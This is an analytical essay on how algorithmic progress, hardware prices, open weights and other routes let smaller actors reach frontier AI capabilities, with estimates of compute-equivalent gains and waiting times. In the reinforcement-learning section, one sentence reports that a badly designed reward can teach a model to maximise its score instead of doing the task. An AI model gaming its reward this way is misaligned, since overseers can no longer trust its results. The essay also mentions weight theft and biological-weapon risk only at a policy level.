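Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, explained the low figures on the same day in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He wrote that algorithmic progress now dominates capability growth, so the size of a training run has become a poor guide to what the model can do. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the essay, reports his view that a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 FLOP in one run. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because laboratories use so much of it for experiments,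 synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

backslashN finds this alarming. Some plans for international agreements would let researchers publish new algorithms freely, on the theory that governments can monitor every computing cluster large enough to use them. If a frontier model takes less compute than the planners assumed, more unmonitored clusters are large enough. The worry is reasonable, but a reader of Anthropic's announcement still could not build a Claude model with 10^26 FLOP. The company disclosed the size of its runs and kept its methods to itself.

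### Gains that grow with the size of the run

Researchers measure the value of a better method by its *compute-equivalent gain*, the factor by which it cuts the compute needed to reach the same performance. If the old method takes 10^20 FLOP to reach some score and the new one takes 5 × 10^19, the gain is 2.

Many estimates treat the gain as a single number. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a study from MIT, make it a function of compute, *f(C)*, defined so that

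**the new method with C ÷ f(C) operations performs as well as the old method with C.**

For a *scale-independent* method, *f(C)* is the same for small and large runs. The advantage of a *scale-dependent* method appears or grows only with large compute. Davidson (2026) illustrates this in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* with made-up numbers for mixture-of-experts models, which might give a gain of 1.1 times at 10^20 FLOP and 4 times at 10^25. The table compares his example with a scale-independent method, also made up, at nanochat's prices.

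| Method | Run that used to take 10^20 FLOP (about $190) | Run that used to take 10^25 FLOP (about $19 million) |
|---|---|---|
| Scale-independent | Gain of 2; now costs about $95 | Gain of 2; now costs about $9.5 million |
| Scale-dependent | Gain of 1.1; now costs about $170 | Gain of 4; now costs about $4.7 million |

A student would much rather read about the scale-independent method, and a large laboratory would rather read about the scale-dependent one.

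The growth of the gain follows from how models improve with compute. A model's *loss* measures how badly it predicts text, so lower is better. Above a floor that no model can get under, the loss falls roughly as a power of compute. For the old method, write it as a × C^−α, and for the new one as b × C^−β. Setting the two equal and solving for the compute that the new method needs gives

**f(C) = constant × C^(1 − α/β).**

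If the two exponents are equal, the power of C is zero and the gain is the same at every size. If β is larger, the gain grows with compute. With α = 0.08 and β = 0.10, for example, every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by about 1.6, and going from 10^20 to 10^25 FLOP multiplies it by 10. A small difference between the exponents therefore has a large effect over the range between a hobbyist's run and a frontier one, and a small error in measuring them has a large effect on the answer.

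### What the methods do in small runs

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, sorted seven well-known methods into the two classes, which they call compute-dependent and compute-independent. They estimated each method's gain from the papers that introduced or tested it. They then trained copies of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, adding one method at a time, and counted how many training steps each copy needed to match the plain model's final loss.

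| Method | What it does | Class | Gain estimated from papers | Measured gain, 50 million parameters | Measured gain, 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Relates every token to the others at once (*attention*); nearly all language models use it | Scale-dependent | 20–50 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Mixture of experts | Uses only some of the parameters for each token | Scale-dependent | 7–11 | Not tested | Not tested |
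| Sparse attention | Relates each token to only some of the earlier ones | Scale-dependent | 4.8–7 | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention | Shares part of the attention calculation to save memory | Scale-dependent | About 1 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Rotary position embeddings | Encode how far apart tokens are | Scale-independent | 1.7 | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Layer normalisation | Keeps the numbers inside the network in a steady range | Scale-independent | 1.67 | 1.84 | 1.42 |
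| FlashAttention | Arranges the same arithmetic to suit the chip's memory | Scale-independent | 1, but 2–4 times faster | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| The last three together | | | | 3.48 | 1.80 |

A gain below 1 means a method needs more compute than the plain version to reach the same result. In the smaller model, sparse attention needed nearly twice as much. In the larger model, the two scale-dependent methods needed about the same amount as the plain version. Sanderson and colleagues never ran a model big enough for either method to save compute, so the evidence that they do at scale comes from other researchers' papers.

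The figures for the larger model are also inconsistent. Both scale-dependent methods reached a lower loss than the plain model, which by the study's definition should give a gain of at least 1. It is safest to treat them as about even with the plain model. Multi-query attention is a slightly odd test case, since its main benefit comes when running a model rather than training it. In the paper that introduced it, it made text generation about 12 times faster.

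The three scale-independent methods helped at both model sizes. At the smaller size, their combined gain of 3.5 would let someone with $190 match a $660 run. But the gain fell to 1.8 when the model roughly doubled in size, which is unexpected for methods that are supposed to work equally well at any scale. The team had the budget for only 50,000 training steps per model, while fully training a full-sized one takes about 600,000. Results from two sizes, with training cut short, are not enough to establish whether the gain would keep falling.

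Ho and others estimated that better algorithms made language-model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to reproduce that figure piece by piece on small models, in work first published in November 2025 and since revised.

The experiments started with the LSTM, a network that reads text one token at a time and handled most language tasks before the Transformer, and then tested later improvements. Most of the individual changes to the Transformer cut compute by less than half. All the tested improvements together, including the switch from the LSTM, gave a 7.9-fold gain, compared with the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying their separate gains. Because the improvements partly do the same job, someone who adopts ten published tricks should not expect the full gain from each.

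The team could not test everything and took three more factors from other papers: about 2 for mixture of experts, 3 for better datasets and 1.6 for better tokenizers (the programs that split text into tokens). This brings the total to

7.9 × 2 × 3 × 1.6 ≈ 76,

which is about 290 times short of 22,000.

They attribute the missing part to scale. They trained Transformers and LSTMs of increasing size and found that the Transformer's loss fell faster as compute grew. Its advantage was 7.9 times at an easy loss target and 29 times at a harder one. Extrapolating the fitted curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023, gives an advantage of 352 times.

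A second scale-dependent change is in how to divide a growing budget between model size and training text. In 2020 a team led by Kaplan advised putting more of it into larger models than into more text. In 2022 the team behind the Chinchilla model found that parameters and text should grow equally. The two rules give similar results in small runs but diverge in large ones. At 2023 budgets, switching to the newer rule cuts the resources needed by a factor of 3.7.

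Multiplying the gains from the two scale-dependent changes by 2.6 for everything else gives a total of about 3,360. Because the gains multiply, Gundlach and colleagues divide the credit on a logarithmic scale, which gives the two changes 88% of that total. The 22,000 figure is still about 6.5 times larger, and they suggest data selection, better tokenizers, errors in the exponents or many small innovations as possible causes of the gap.

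All the large numbers here rest on extrapolation. The biggest Transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, about a twentieth of nanochat's, and the 2023 budget equals about 340 nanochat runs. The two changes still accounted for most of the gain when the team varied the difference in exponents by 25% in either direction. But better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap, and few researchers have studied how LSTMs scale. The general direction is easier to trust than the factor of 352. Sanderson and colleagues estimate the Transformer's gain at 20 to 50 times at about 10^19 FLOP, and Ho's group estimates it at 60 times. Gundlach and colleagues' own curves give 77 times at 2017 budgets.

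How much a publication seems to offer also depends on the starting point. Anyone training a model today already uses a Transformer, a design that has been public since 2017, so its advantage over the LSTM is not a further gain for them. Gundlach and colleagues point out that as mixture-of-experts models grow, their advantage over an LSTM keeps increasing, but their advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays at a factor of 2. (Sanderson and Davidson, by contrast, both treat the advantage of mixture of experts as scale-dependent.) A headline figure like 22,000 is therefore a poor guide to how much the next paper will help anyone, whatever their budget.

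A more recent paper, *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026), measured small-scale gains directly. Patel and Han took one published model recipe and one public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained combinations of them, using up to 10^19 FLOP, or about $19 of rented computing time. At that size, six years of better recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain, and six years of better datasets gave a 12-fold one. They compared the models on ten fairly easy tests rather than on loss, which depends on the text used to measure it. Their figure for data is much higher than the factor of 3 that Gundlach and colleagues borrowed and called highly uncertain.

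The two direct experiments on Transformers gave fairly similar results for the recipes. Someone who already trains a small Transformer can get perhaps 2 to 4 times more out of their compute by adopting published improvements to the model and the training procedure. This is useful to a student but does very little to close the gap with the frontier. Even if someone with $10,000 got a 100-fold gain that nobody else got, they could do only about 0.5% of the work of a 10^26 FLOP run.

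### Finding a method and profiting from it

Discovering a method can take far less compute than using it. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 innovations used in the main training stage of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, including ones inherited from their predecessors. For each innovation, he used the original paper to estimate the number of operations in its experiments and the speed of the hardware.

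"Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the Transformer, used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on eight chips of a 2016 design. One nanochat run uses the same number of operations, so the paper's experiments would cost less than $100 today. A quarter of the innovations took almost no operations. Most of these produce mathematically identical results faster, so their inventors didn't need to train a whole model to check them. Some of them still required a lot of hardware. ZeRO, a way of dividing a training run among many chips, took the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

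Barnett then asked how many of the innovations researchers could have developed under a strict limit on compute. About half would have needed no more operations than training GPT-2 did, and about half would have needed no more than eight H100s, the hardware nanochat uses.

This is compatible with Gundlach and colleagues' finding that large budgets bring most of the gains, because one study measures the compute needed to find a method and the other the compute needed to benefit from it. Finding the Transformer took the compute of one nanochat run, while getting 352 times the value of an LSTM out of it takes the compute of a notable 2023 model. An outsider may therefore be able to invent a method that only a large company can exploit. Other methods take more compute to find than to apply, and for the one in *LinMix* the difference was large.

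Barnett's numbers understate the compute that discovery takes in practice, because they leave out failed experiments, the earlier work that each paper built on, and later tests of whether the method works in larger models. They also leave out methods that closed laboratories never published. But researchers with less compute might have managed with fewer or smaller experiments. Among innovations that used a significant number of operations, compute use grew about 2.5 times a year. On that trend, the median innovation in 2028 would take 10^24 FLOP, or about $1.9 million.

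Small experiments can also miss methods that work only at scale. A researcher who tried sparse attention only on the 50-million-parameter model would have seen worse results and probably dropped the idea. Gundlach and colleagues note that limited compute can stop people from discovering scale-dependent methods as well as from using them. A frontier laboratory that reports a method working at 10^25 FLOP therefore gives its rivals both the idea and the result of a test that would have cost millions of dollars, and spares them from testing the ideas that failed.

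How much that is worth depends on how far compute holds research back. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which progress in software is proportional to

**(research labour)^0.55 × (compute for experiments)^0.45.**

Under this model, a laboratory with as many researchers as its rival but a tenth of the compute advances at about 35% of the rival's speed. The exponents are assumptions, but such a laboratory has a lot to gain from reading about experiments it could not run, if it is large enough to use the results.

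Universities often lack a frontier budget. In *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) examined 650 notable AI models and found that academic laboratories' share of the most compute-intensive ones fell from about 65% in the early 2010s to about 10% in the early 2020s. The largest academic-led language model used less than 1% of the compute of industry's largest, even with a US national laboratory's supercomputers. Money is part of the reason. Large clusters also need dedicated engineers to keep them running, and academic teams are often a few doctoral students. Many academics responded by studying models that companies had released.

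### DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek-V3 is the best-known case of published methods helping someone with money but restricted hardware. DeepSeek trained it on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia slowed down to comply with American export rules. Sanderson and colleagues report that the whole run took 2.788 million chip-hours. Meta used 30.84 million hours on full-speed H100s, about 11 times as many, to train Llama 3.1 405B, which performed about as well or worse.

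The comparison overstates what any one method achieved. The two companies' chips, data and many of their techniques differed, and some observers doubt DeepSeek's figures. Sanderson and colleagues credit a combination of mixture of experts, a form of attention that compresses what the model stores about earlier tokens, and calculations with fewer digits per number.

DeepSeek found many of the methods it used for V3 in other people's papers. Barnett counts 17 innovations for V3, five of which DeepSeek had developed. The share of outside ideas is probably higher than that suggests, because companies tend to cite their own work. Some of those ideas came from American companies, while the US government was trying to keep advanced chips out of China. Nobody knows how long DeepSeek would have needed without the outside ideas. Since it had developed five of the methods itself, it could probably have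 found some of the others, but doing so would have used scarce chip time.

DeepSeek's chief executive said the company's problem had been bans on shipments of advanced chips, not money. At $3 per chip-hour, V3's training run would cost about $8.4 million, which is just within reach of a well-funded company. Finishing it in three months would take about 1,300 chips. A group with $1 million could pay for about an eighth of the run.

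Mixture of experts helps a small actor less than its reduction in operations suggests. The chips must still hold every parameter, and they must also pass data to one another quickly, which Sanderson and colleagues cite as a reason to class the method as scale-dependent.

DeepSeek also published its own methods, so American laboratories could benefit in turn. They could read the V3 report and apply its ideas on better chips.

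### Reinforcement learning

The evidence so far is about *pretraining*, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Since 2024, much of the improvement in leading models has come from *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts many tasks, a program grades the attempts, and training strengthens the behavior that led to good grades. Laboratories use it to produce *reasoning models*, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer.

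This kind of training can raise a model's abilities a great deal with almost no change in its pretraining. 机器之心 gives the figures Kaplan used to show this. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had nearly the same pretraining loss, at 0.904, and o3's was barely lower, at 0.902. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, GPT-4o scored 127, o1 142.5 and o3 149. GPT-4.5 had a much lower pretraining loss of 0.876 but scored only 137. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, but their scores rose from 130 to 132.9 to 140.5.

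If reinforcement learning adds this much to a model that already exists, a person might be able to apply a published recipe to an open-weight model and skip the expensive stage. The compute would not obviously stop them. Suppose a model with 8 billion parameters makes 16 attempts at each of 10,000 problems, and each attempt is 2,000 tokens long. That comes to 320 million tokens. At 2 FLOP per parameter to write a token and 6 to train on it, the total is

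8 × 8 billion × 320 million ≈ 2 × 10^19 FLOP,

or half a nanochat run. At nanochat's speed it would cost about $40, and perhaps several times that in practice, since chips generate text less efficiently than they train on it.

The scores above don't show whether a small model would improve as much as the large ones did, because they come from the richest laboratories in the world. Gundlach and colleagues leave reinforcement learning out of their study and suggest that it may have its own scale-dependent effects. Barnett also leaves it out, but notes that the stages after pretraining had generally used much less compute than pretraining and that this might change.

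Anyone following a published recipe would also need tasks that a program can grade reliably. Anthropic runs thousands of such training environments, according to 机器之心, and Kaplan warns that even one badly designed reward can teach a model to maximize its score instead of doing the task. Building these environments takes labour and skill that a paper on the training method does not provide.

Reasoning models also cost more to use. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the switch to reasoning gave about the same gain as ten times more pretraining compute, but required substantially more compute for each answer. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, adds that some recent models keep improving when a user gives them far more compute per task than they had in training, so a richer user can get better work out of the same model. For a user with a small budget, the total cost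 depends on how many answers they want. At V4-Pro's listed price, one answer with 20,000 tokens of reasoning costs about seven cents, and a million such answers cost about $70,000.

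## How long does a compute barrier last?

Hardly anyone can use a frontier training method in the year it comes out, but reaching the same performance gets cheaper every year. In 2017, it cost more than $1,000 to train a program that correctly labelled 93% of the photos in ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. By 2021, it cost $5. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) give this example in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* and use a simple model to work out who benefits from falling costs.

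### Two effects of falling costs

In their model, money buys operations and operations buy performance, meaning a direct measurement such as a model's loss. An investment of *i* dollars pays for f_h(i) operations, where f_h depends on the price of hardware. A training run with that many operations reaches a performance that depends on the algorithms, f_a, so

**performance = f_a(f_h(i)).**

Over time, a dollar buys more computation, and the same amount of computation produces a more capable model. The number of operations a dollar buys on AI chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. Algorithms improved too. Training GPT-3 cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million in cloud computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic said it could match the model for a tenth of that.

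Let *g* be the factor by which the two improvements together cut the cost of a given level of performance each year. A level that costs C dollars today will cost C ÷ g^t dollars after *t* years, so more actors will be able to afford it. This is the *access effect*. An actor who keeps spending B dollars will, after *t* years, get the performance that B × g^t dollars would buy today. This increase is the *performance effect*.

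Large investors stay ahead because falling costs also let them train more capable models with the same budget, which is called the performance effect. Suppose that costs fall threefold a year and that a new capability would take a $300 million training run today. A laboratory that spends $100 million per run will reach it in one year, a group with $1 million in 5.2 years, and a person with $10,000 in 9.4 years. When the group gets there, the laboratory's $100 million will buy what $30 billion would buy today, so the laboratory will have capabilities that the group can't yet reach. As long as the laboratory spends 100 times as much per run, the group will stay 4.2 years behind.

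In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz call the time before others catch up the *critical period*. They want governments and leading companies to use it to test for dangerous abilities and build defences. They expect it to be short, but in the example it lasts more than four years for the group and more than eight for the individual.

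The basic model assumes that budgets stay constant, that everyone gets each improvement immediately, and that actors can use only the models they train themselves. Pilz and colleagues later relax all three assumptions. Leaders' budgets have grown a lot. GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023, more than 20 times as much as GPT-3. If leaders double their spending per run every two years and a follower's budget stays flat, then at g = 3 the follower waits about four months longer for each successive year's frontier models. *Our latest work*, a running list of Epoch AI's findings, puts the growth in Anthropic's total compute spending at fourfold a year. If spending on single runs grew that fast, each year would add 15 months to the wait. It probably hasn't, since many of the 2026 Claude models took under 10^26 FLOP to train.

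Secrecy also slows followers. OpenAI described GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms in 2019 but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4. A method kept inside one laboratory lowers only that laboratory's costs, so *g* is smaller for outsiders. Publishing the method raises *g* for them.

### Performance ceilings

A leader's advantage shrinks once extra performance stops being useful. Programs have read handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, and a thousand times more compute would hardly improve on that. Efficiency gains keep reducing the compute needed to reach the same accuracy, so smaller actors catch up.

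Fake images may be close to a ceiling of this kind. Epoch AI reports that American adults could spot images from early versions of Midjourney, an image generator, about 71% of the time. For models released since 2025, the figure is 54%, and guessing would give 50%. A state with the best image model therefore can't fool many more people with each picture than a scammer with a slightly older one.

Hacking is different because defenders improve too. Pilz and colleagues suggest that companies could use their stronger models to find and fix software flaws before attackers with weaker models exploit them. A model that is dangerous in 2026 might therefore be much less dangerous by the time a small group can afford to train its equal. They are less hopeful about biology, where defence may be much harder than attack even with a better model. Compute may also be a weak barrier there from the start.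 AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10^20 FLOP to train, or about $190 at nanochat's price per FLOP. Pilz and colleagues note that similarly specialised models could help someone design a biological weapon.

### The waiting time

Setting C ÷ g^t equal to a budget B and solving for *t* gives the number of years until that budget is enough:

**t = ln(C ÷ B) ÷ ln(g).**

A $100 million run has to become a thousand times cheaper before an actor with $100,000 can afford it. How long this takes depends heavily on *g*. Researchers have published estimates of *g* of about 3, 6 and 13, but these measure different things.

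The estimate of 3 comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which is also the source of the 22,000-fold figure. Using more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023, the paper found that the compute needed to reach a fixed score at predicting text halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold improvement a year. This estimate covers only pretraining algorithms.

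In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put 38 tests on a single scale and estimated that the training compute needed to reach a given score fell sixfold each year. The estimate counts any improvement in scores that doesn't come from more training compute, including gains from better data and longer reasoning, although longer reasoning requires the user to run more compute for every answer.

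The estimate of 13 is for running models. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracked the lowest price at which anyone could get a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games.

| Yearly factor *g* | What gets cheaper | Years for a thousandfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Pretraining a model to a fixed score, counted in operations | 6.3 |
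| 6 | Training a model to a given overall capability, counted in operations | 3.9 |
| 13 | Running a model to a given score, in dollars | 2.7 |

The two training rates leave out hardware improvements. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), the computing that a dollar buys grows about 1.3-fold a year, which multiplies the gain from algorithms. Including hardware raises the rate of 3 to 3.9 and shortens the wait to 5.1 years. It raises the rate of 6 to 7.8 and shortens the wait to 3.4 years. The figure of 13 already includes hardware because it is based on prices.

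Someone who used 13 for a training run would therefore underestimate how long the barrier lasts. The running price indicates when a person can afford a certain kind of answer from an existing model, while the training rates indicate when they could build the model themselves.

The training rates are also quite uncertain. Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate of the halving time has a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months, so a thousandfold fall, which is about ten halvings, could take about 4 to 12 years. The 2025 estimate of the yearly factor ranges from 1 to 50. At 50, a thousandfold fall would take 1.8 years, and at 1 it would never happen. The estimate depends on how much models improve with extra compute, which the team could measure only on three generations of Llama models. Those gave yearly factors of 5, 4 and 20.

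*g* is not constant either. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a given score falls 75-fold a year when a model first achieves it, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new ability until competitors arrive. If the rate slows evenly over those two years and then stays at 4.7-fold a year, a tenfold fall takes about 7 months, a thousandfold fall 2.7 years and a millionfold fall 7.2 years. At a constant 13-fold a year, these would take 11 months, 2.7 years and 5.4 years.

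Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found a similar spread when they sorted models by score on a test of graduate-level science questions. Prices fell 31-fold a year in the top group and 1.7-fold in the bottom group. Overall, they estimated that running prices for the best-value models fell 5- to 10-fold a year. They then looked only at open-weight models, which any company can compete to host, and removed the effect of cheaper hardware. That left about a threefold gain from algorithms.

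Some of the fall in prices may also come from subsidies. Nils Lehr, a reader who commented on Roodman and Bye's article, objected that AI companies sell at a loss with investors' money. For an attacker, a subsidised price is as useful as a price that is low because the company's costs are low, for as long as the subsidy lasts.

### GPT-2, from $43,000 to $73

GPT-2 is a useful check on these rates because many people have trained equivalent models since 2019. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 in four versions, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters, but at first released only the smallest, with 124 million. It released the 355-million version in May and the 774-million version in August, watching for misuse in between.

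Two days after the August release, Brown University students Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen published their own 1.5-billion-parameter copy of GPT-2. OpenAI had not released its training text, so they collected a similar set of web pages themselves. They used about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google provided free. OpenAI released its own full version in November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse.

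Holding back the weights therefore delayed a public copy by about six months. Karpathy estimates that OpenAI's original run cost about $43,000, for 32 of Google's AI chips running for a week at $8 an hour each. The students had as much compute as OpenAI had used, so by the formula their wait was zero. Their delay came from writing the code, collecting the text and training the model, not from waiting for costs to fall.

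The price has fallen a long way since then. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy's figures for January 2026, when nanochat matched GPT-2's average score on 22 tests in just over three hours. The project's public leaderboard shows a slightly faster run a week later.

| Date | Training run | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's full GPT-2 | $43,000 |
| August 2019 | Gokaslan and Cohen's copy | $50,000 |
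| October 2025 | nanochat, 12 hours on eight H100s | $290 |
| January 2026 | nanochat, 3.04 hours | $73 |
| February 2026 | nanochat, 2.76 hours | $66 |

GPT-2's cost fell from $43,000 to $73 in seven years, which is about 600-fold, or 2.5-fold a year, including the effect of cheaper hardware. At 3.9-fold a year, it would have reached $73 after 4.7 years, around the end of 2023, more than two years earlier than it did.

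Part of the delay may be that few people were trying. The cost fell fourfold between October 2025 and January 2026, while Karpathy and others were working on it. The smallest GPT-2 has also had a lot of attention. Willison (2024) describes code that could train it in 90 minutes for $20 in May 2024. That month, programmers began competing to reach a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight H100s, starting from a model of that size. According to METR (2026), a research group that measures what AI systems can do, 36 contributors had cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes by March 2026. At nanochat's rental price, the cost fell from $18 to 57 cents, or about 6.5-fold a year.

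Among the winning ideas, METR found that techniques taken directly from papers and software libraries made training 6.7 times faster, and adapted versions of existing work contributed another factor of 3. Ideas that contributors invented for the contest added a factor of only 1.6. The access effect therefore relied mostly on other people's publications, few of which were about making GPT-2 cheaper to train. By the time a person can afford to match a frontier model, its original recipe will be years out of date. They will use whatever methods are public by then, so the steady flow of publications matters more to them than any single frontier report.

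Estimates of the total gain since 2019 depend on what is counted. METR cites one analysis that finds a 707-fold speedup on the same hardware and another that finds a 75-fold cut in cost. Both find that the number of operations needed falls only about 1.6- to 1.7-fold a year. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* also gives 1.6 a year with data and model size fixed.

The rate of 2.5 is a reasonable slow case for the 2026 frontier. The table shows how long actors with the budgets used earlier would have to wait before they could match a 10^26 FLOP run, which costs about $190 million today.

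| Budget | At 2.5-fold a year, as for GPT-2 | At 3.9-fold a year | At 7.8-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 10.8 years | 7.2 years | 4.8 years |
| $1 million | 5.7 years | 3.9 years | 2.6 years |
| $10 million | 3.2 years | 2.2 years | 1.4 years |

### Running a recent model at home

People who only need to run a model, not train one, can do so much sooner. Epoch AI found that a single top gaming card costing under $2,500, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090, can run models that match the best from 6 to 12 months earlier. In July 2025, for example, a 32-billion-parameter model from the South Korean company LG scored 74% on graduate-level science questions, nearly matching the 75% scored by OpenAI's o1, one of the strongest models of December 2024.

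If training costs fall by a factor of 3.9 to 7.8 each year, a person with $2,500 would wait between 5.5 and 8.3 years to train a model as capable as one that cost $190 million. The wait to run an equally capable model on a gaming card is much shorter because companies keep training small, strong models and releasing the weights. If they stopped, that wait would start to grow, however cheap computing became.

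That December, Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) repeated the finding and drew the policy lesson that whatever the best models can do will probably be widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year. That seems too strong for the most demanding tasks. Epoch AI warns that developers of small models are more likely to tune them to particular tests, so the real lag may be longer. *How far behind are open models?* reports that open models of all sizes trail by 4 to 6 months on public tests but by 8 to 10 months on tests whose questions are private. Multiple-choice questions are also weak evidence of how well a model would do long jobs such as breaking into a network, where it has to take many steps in a row without going wrong.

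The single-card result dates from August 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a newer figure, a four-month lag as of May 2026, but that figure is for the best open models of any size, and models like V4-Pro don't fit on a gaming card. Small models have continued to improve, and in November 2026 Willison was running Qwen 3.8, a 27-billion-parameter model, on his laptop.

### Whether small actors get the same gains

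Many algorithmic gains grow with the size of the run, so a rate measured at the frontier may overstate progress for smaller runs. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that ten years of better pretraining algorithms may have given only a 20-fold gain at 10^16 FLOP, a run thousands of times smaller than nanochat's. Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, would give a 32-fold gain over the same period. Together these give 640-fold in ten years, or 1.9-fold a year. At that rate, a thousandfold fall in cost takes nearly 11 years.

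This weakens the performance effect for small actors, but it weakens the access effect less. In Davidson's hypothetical example, a student with a small budget hardly gains from mixture of experts. But someone trying to match a model that used to take 10^25 FLOP to train gets the full fourfold gain, because the old method had to run at that scale.

This help shrinks as the price falls, though. Each new method has to improve on a run that earlier methods have already made smaller, and a scale-dependent method offers less at smaller sizes. If *g* fell smoothly from 6 when the run cost $100 million to 2 when it cost $100,000, the wait would be about 6 years, compared with 3.9 at a constant 6. These endpoints are only illustrative. Ho and colleagues say progress may well be faster at 10^25 FLOP than at 10^21, but they lacked the data to test this and assumed the same rate at every size.

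Direct measurements on small runs agree with each other. Patel and Han's six-year gains from recipes and data are about 1.9-fold a year if the two multiply. Multiplying by another 1.3 for hardware gives about 2.5-fold, the same as the rate for GPT-2. For levels of performance that are already cheap to reach, 2- to 2.5-fold a year is probably a better guess than 4- or 8-fold.

### Shortages and memory prices

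The formula also assumes that hardware keeps getting cheaper, but in 2026 demand from AI companies has pushed up the price of memory chips. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports an estimate by Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla that demand for tokens is growing much faster than supply. Supply still grew quickly, with the world's capacity to run AI agents up 4.6-fold in a year by Epoch AI's count.

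A one-time jump in hardware prices adds little to the wait. If all hardware doubled in price and then resumed its usual improvement, the wait would grow by ln(2) ÷ ln(g), which is about six months if g is 3.9 and four months if g is 7.8. A lasting change would matter more. At the slower rate, a thousandfold fall in cost would take 6.3 years instead of 5.1 if hardware prices were frozen, and 8.3 years if the same computing became 30% more expensive every year.

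Memory prices matter most to people who run models on their own machines, since the whole model has to fit in memory. But the models that reach a given score are getting smaller. If they shrink tenfold a year, as Puri found, then even if memory doubled in price, a person would pay about a fifth as much after a year for enough memory to run an equally good model. A shortage is a bigger problem for someone who wants to run the largest open models, or who needs thousands of chips at once and has to outbid the laboratories for them.

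## Can an actor use compute that someone else has already paid for?

The waiting times so far assume that an actor pays for a whole training run. Many never do, because a trained model is a file that costs almost nothing to copy. Others cover only part of the cost by training a model on a stronger model's answers, renting hardware for a few months, or sharing a run with strangers. Each route still has requirements, and each is open to different groups.

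| Route | What the actor still needs | Groups it admits |
|---|---|---|
| Downloading open weights | A gaming card for a small model, about 35 H100s for the largest | All four for small models; hosting the largest for long takes at least a small organised group |
| Distilling a stronger model | A decent model to improve, access to the stronger one, and chips | An individual for one narrow skill; a well-funded company or a state for broad gains |
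| Renting chips | The full rent for the run | Whoever can pay, so the groups stay where their budgets put them |
| Pooling scattered hardware | A machine with several data-centre chips per participant, and many partners | Small groups and companies, for runs far below the frontier |
| Stealing weights | A way in, and hardware to run the model | Mostly states, or everyone if the thief publishes the file |

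### Open weights

In January 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that Epoch AI estimates took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. That much compute would cost about $11 million at nanochat's speed and price. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores only two points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index (150 against 148), and Epoch AI's speculative estimate of its training compute is eleven times as large. Less than six months after GPT-5's release, anyone could download a model that scored close to it without paying for either training run.

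A single release of model weights lowers the barrier for students and governments at the same time. Users only have to wait for the first developer to publish its weights, so it makes little difference to them that most of the strongest laboratories keep theirs private.

Raschka (2026) measured that wait in days in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* For each open model, he found when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which compares models over time. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

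A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better model. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind at its release, and Kimi K3 was 95. I don't see much of a trend. Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

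The lag between open-weight and closed models is longer for hacking. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry compared models on the cybersecurity version of Epoch AI's index. The best open-weight model in October 2026, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160, and Epoch AI put the two leading closed models at 171. Epoch AI warned that some of the scores rest on only a few tests.

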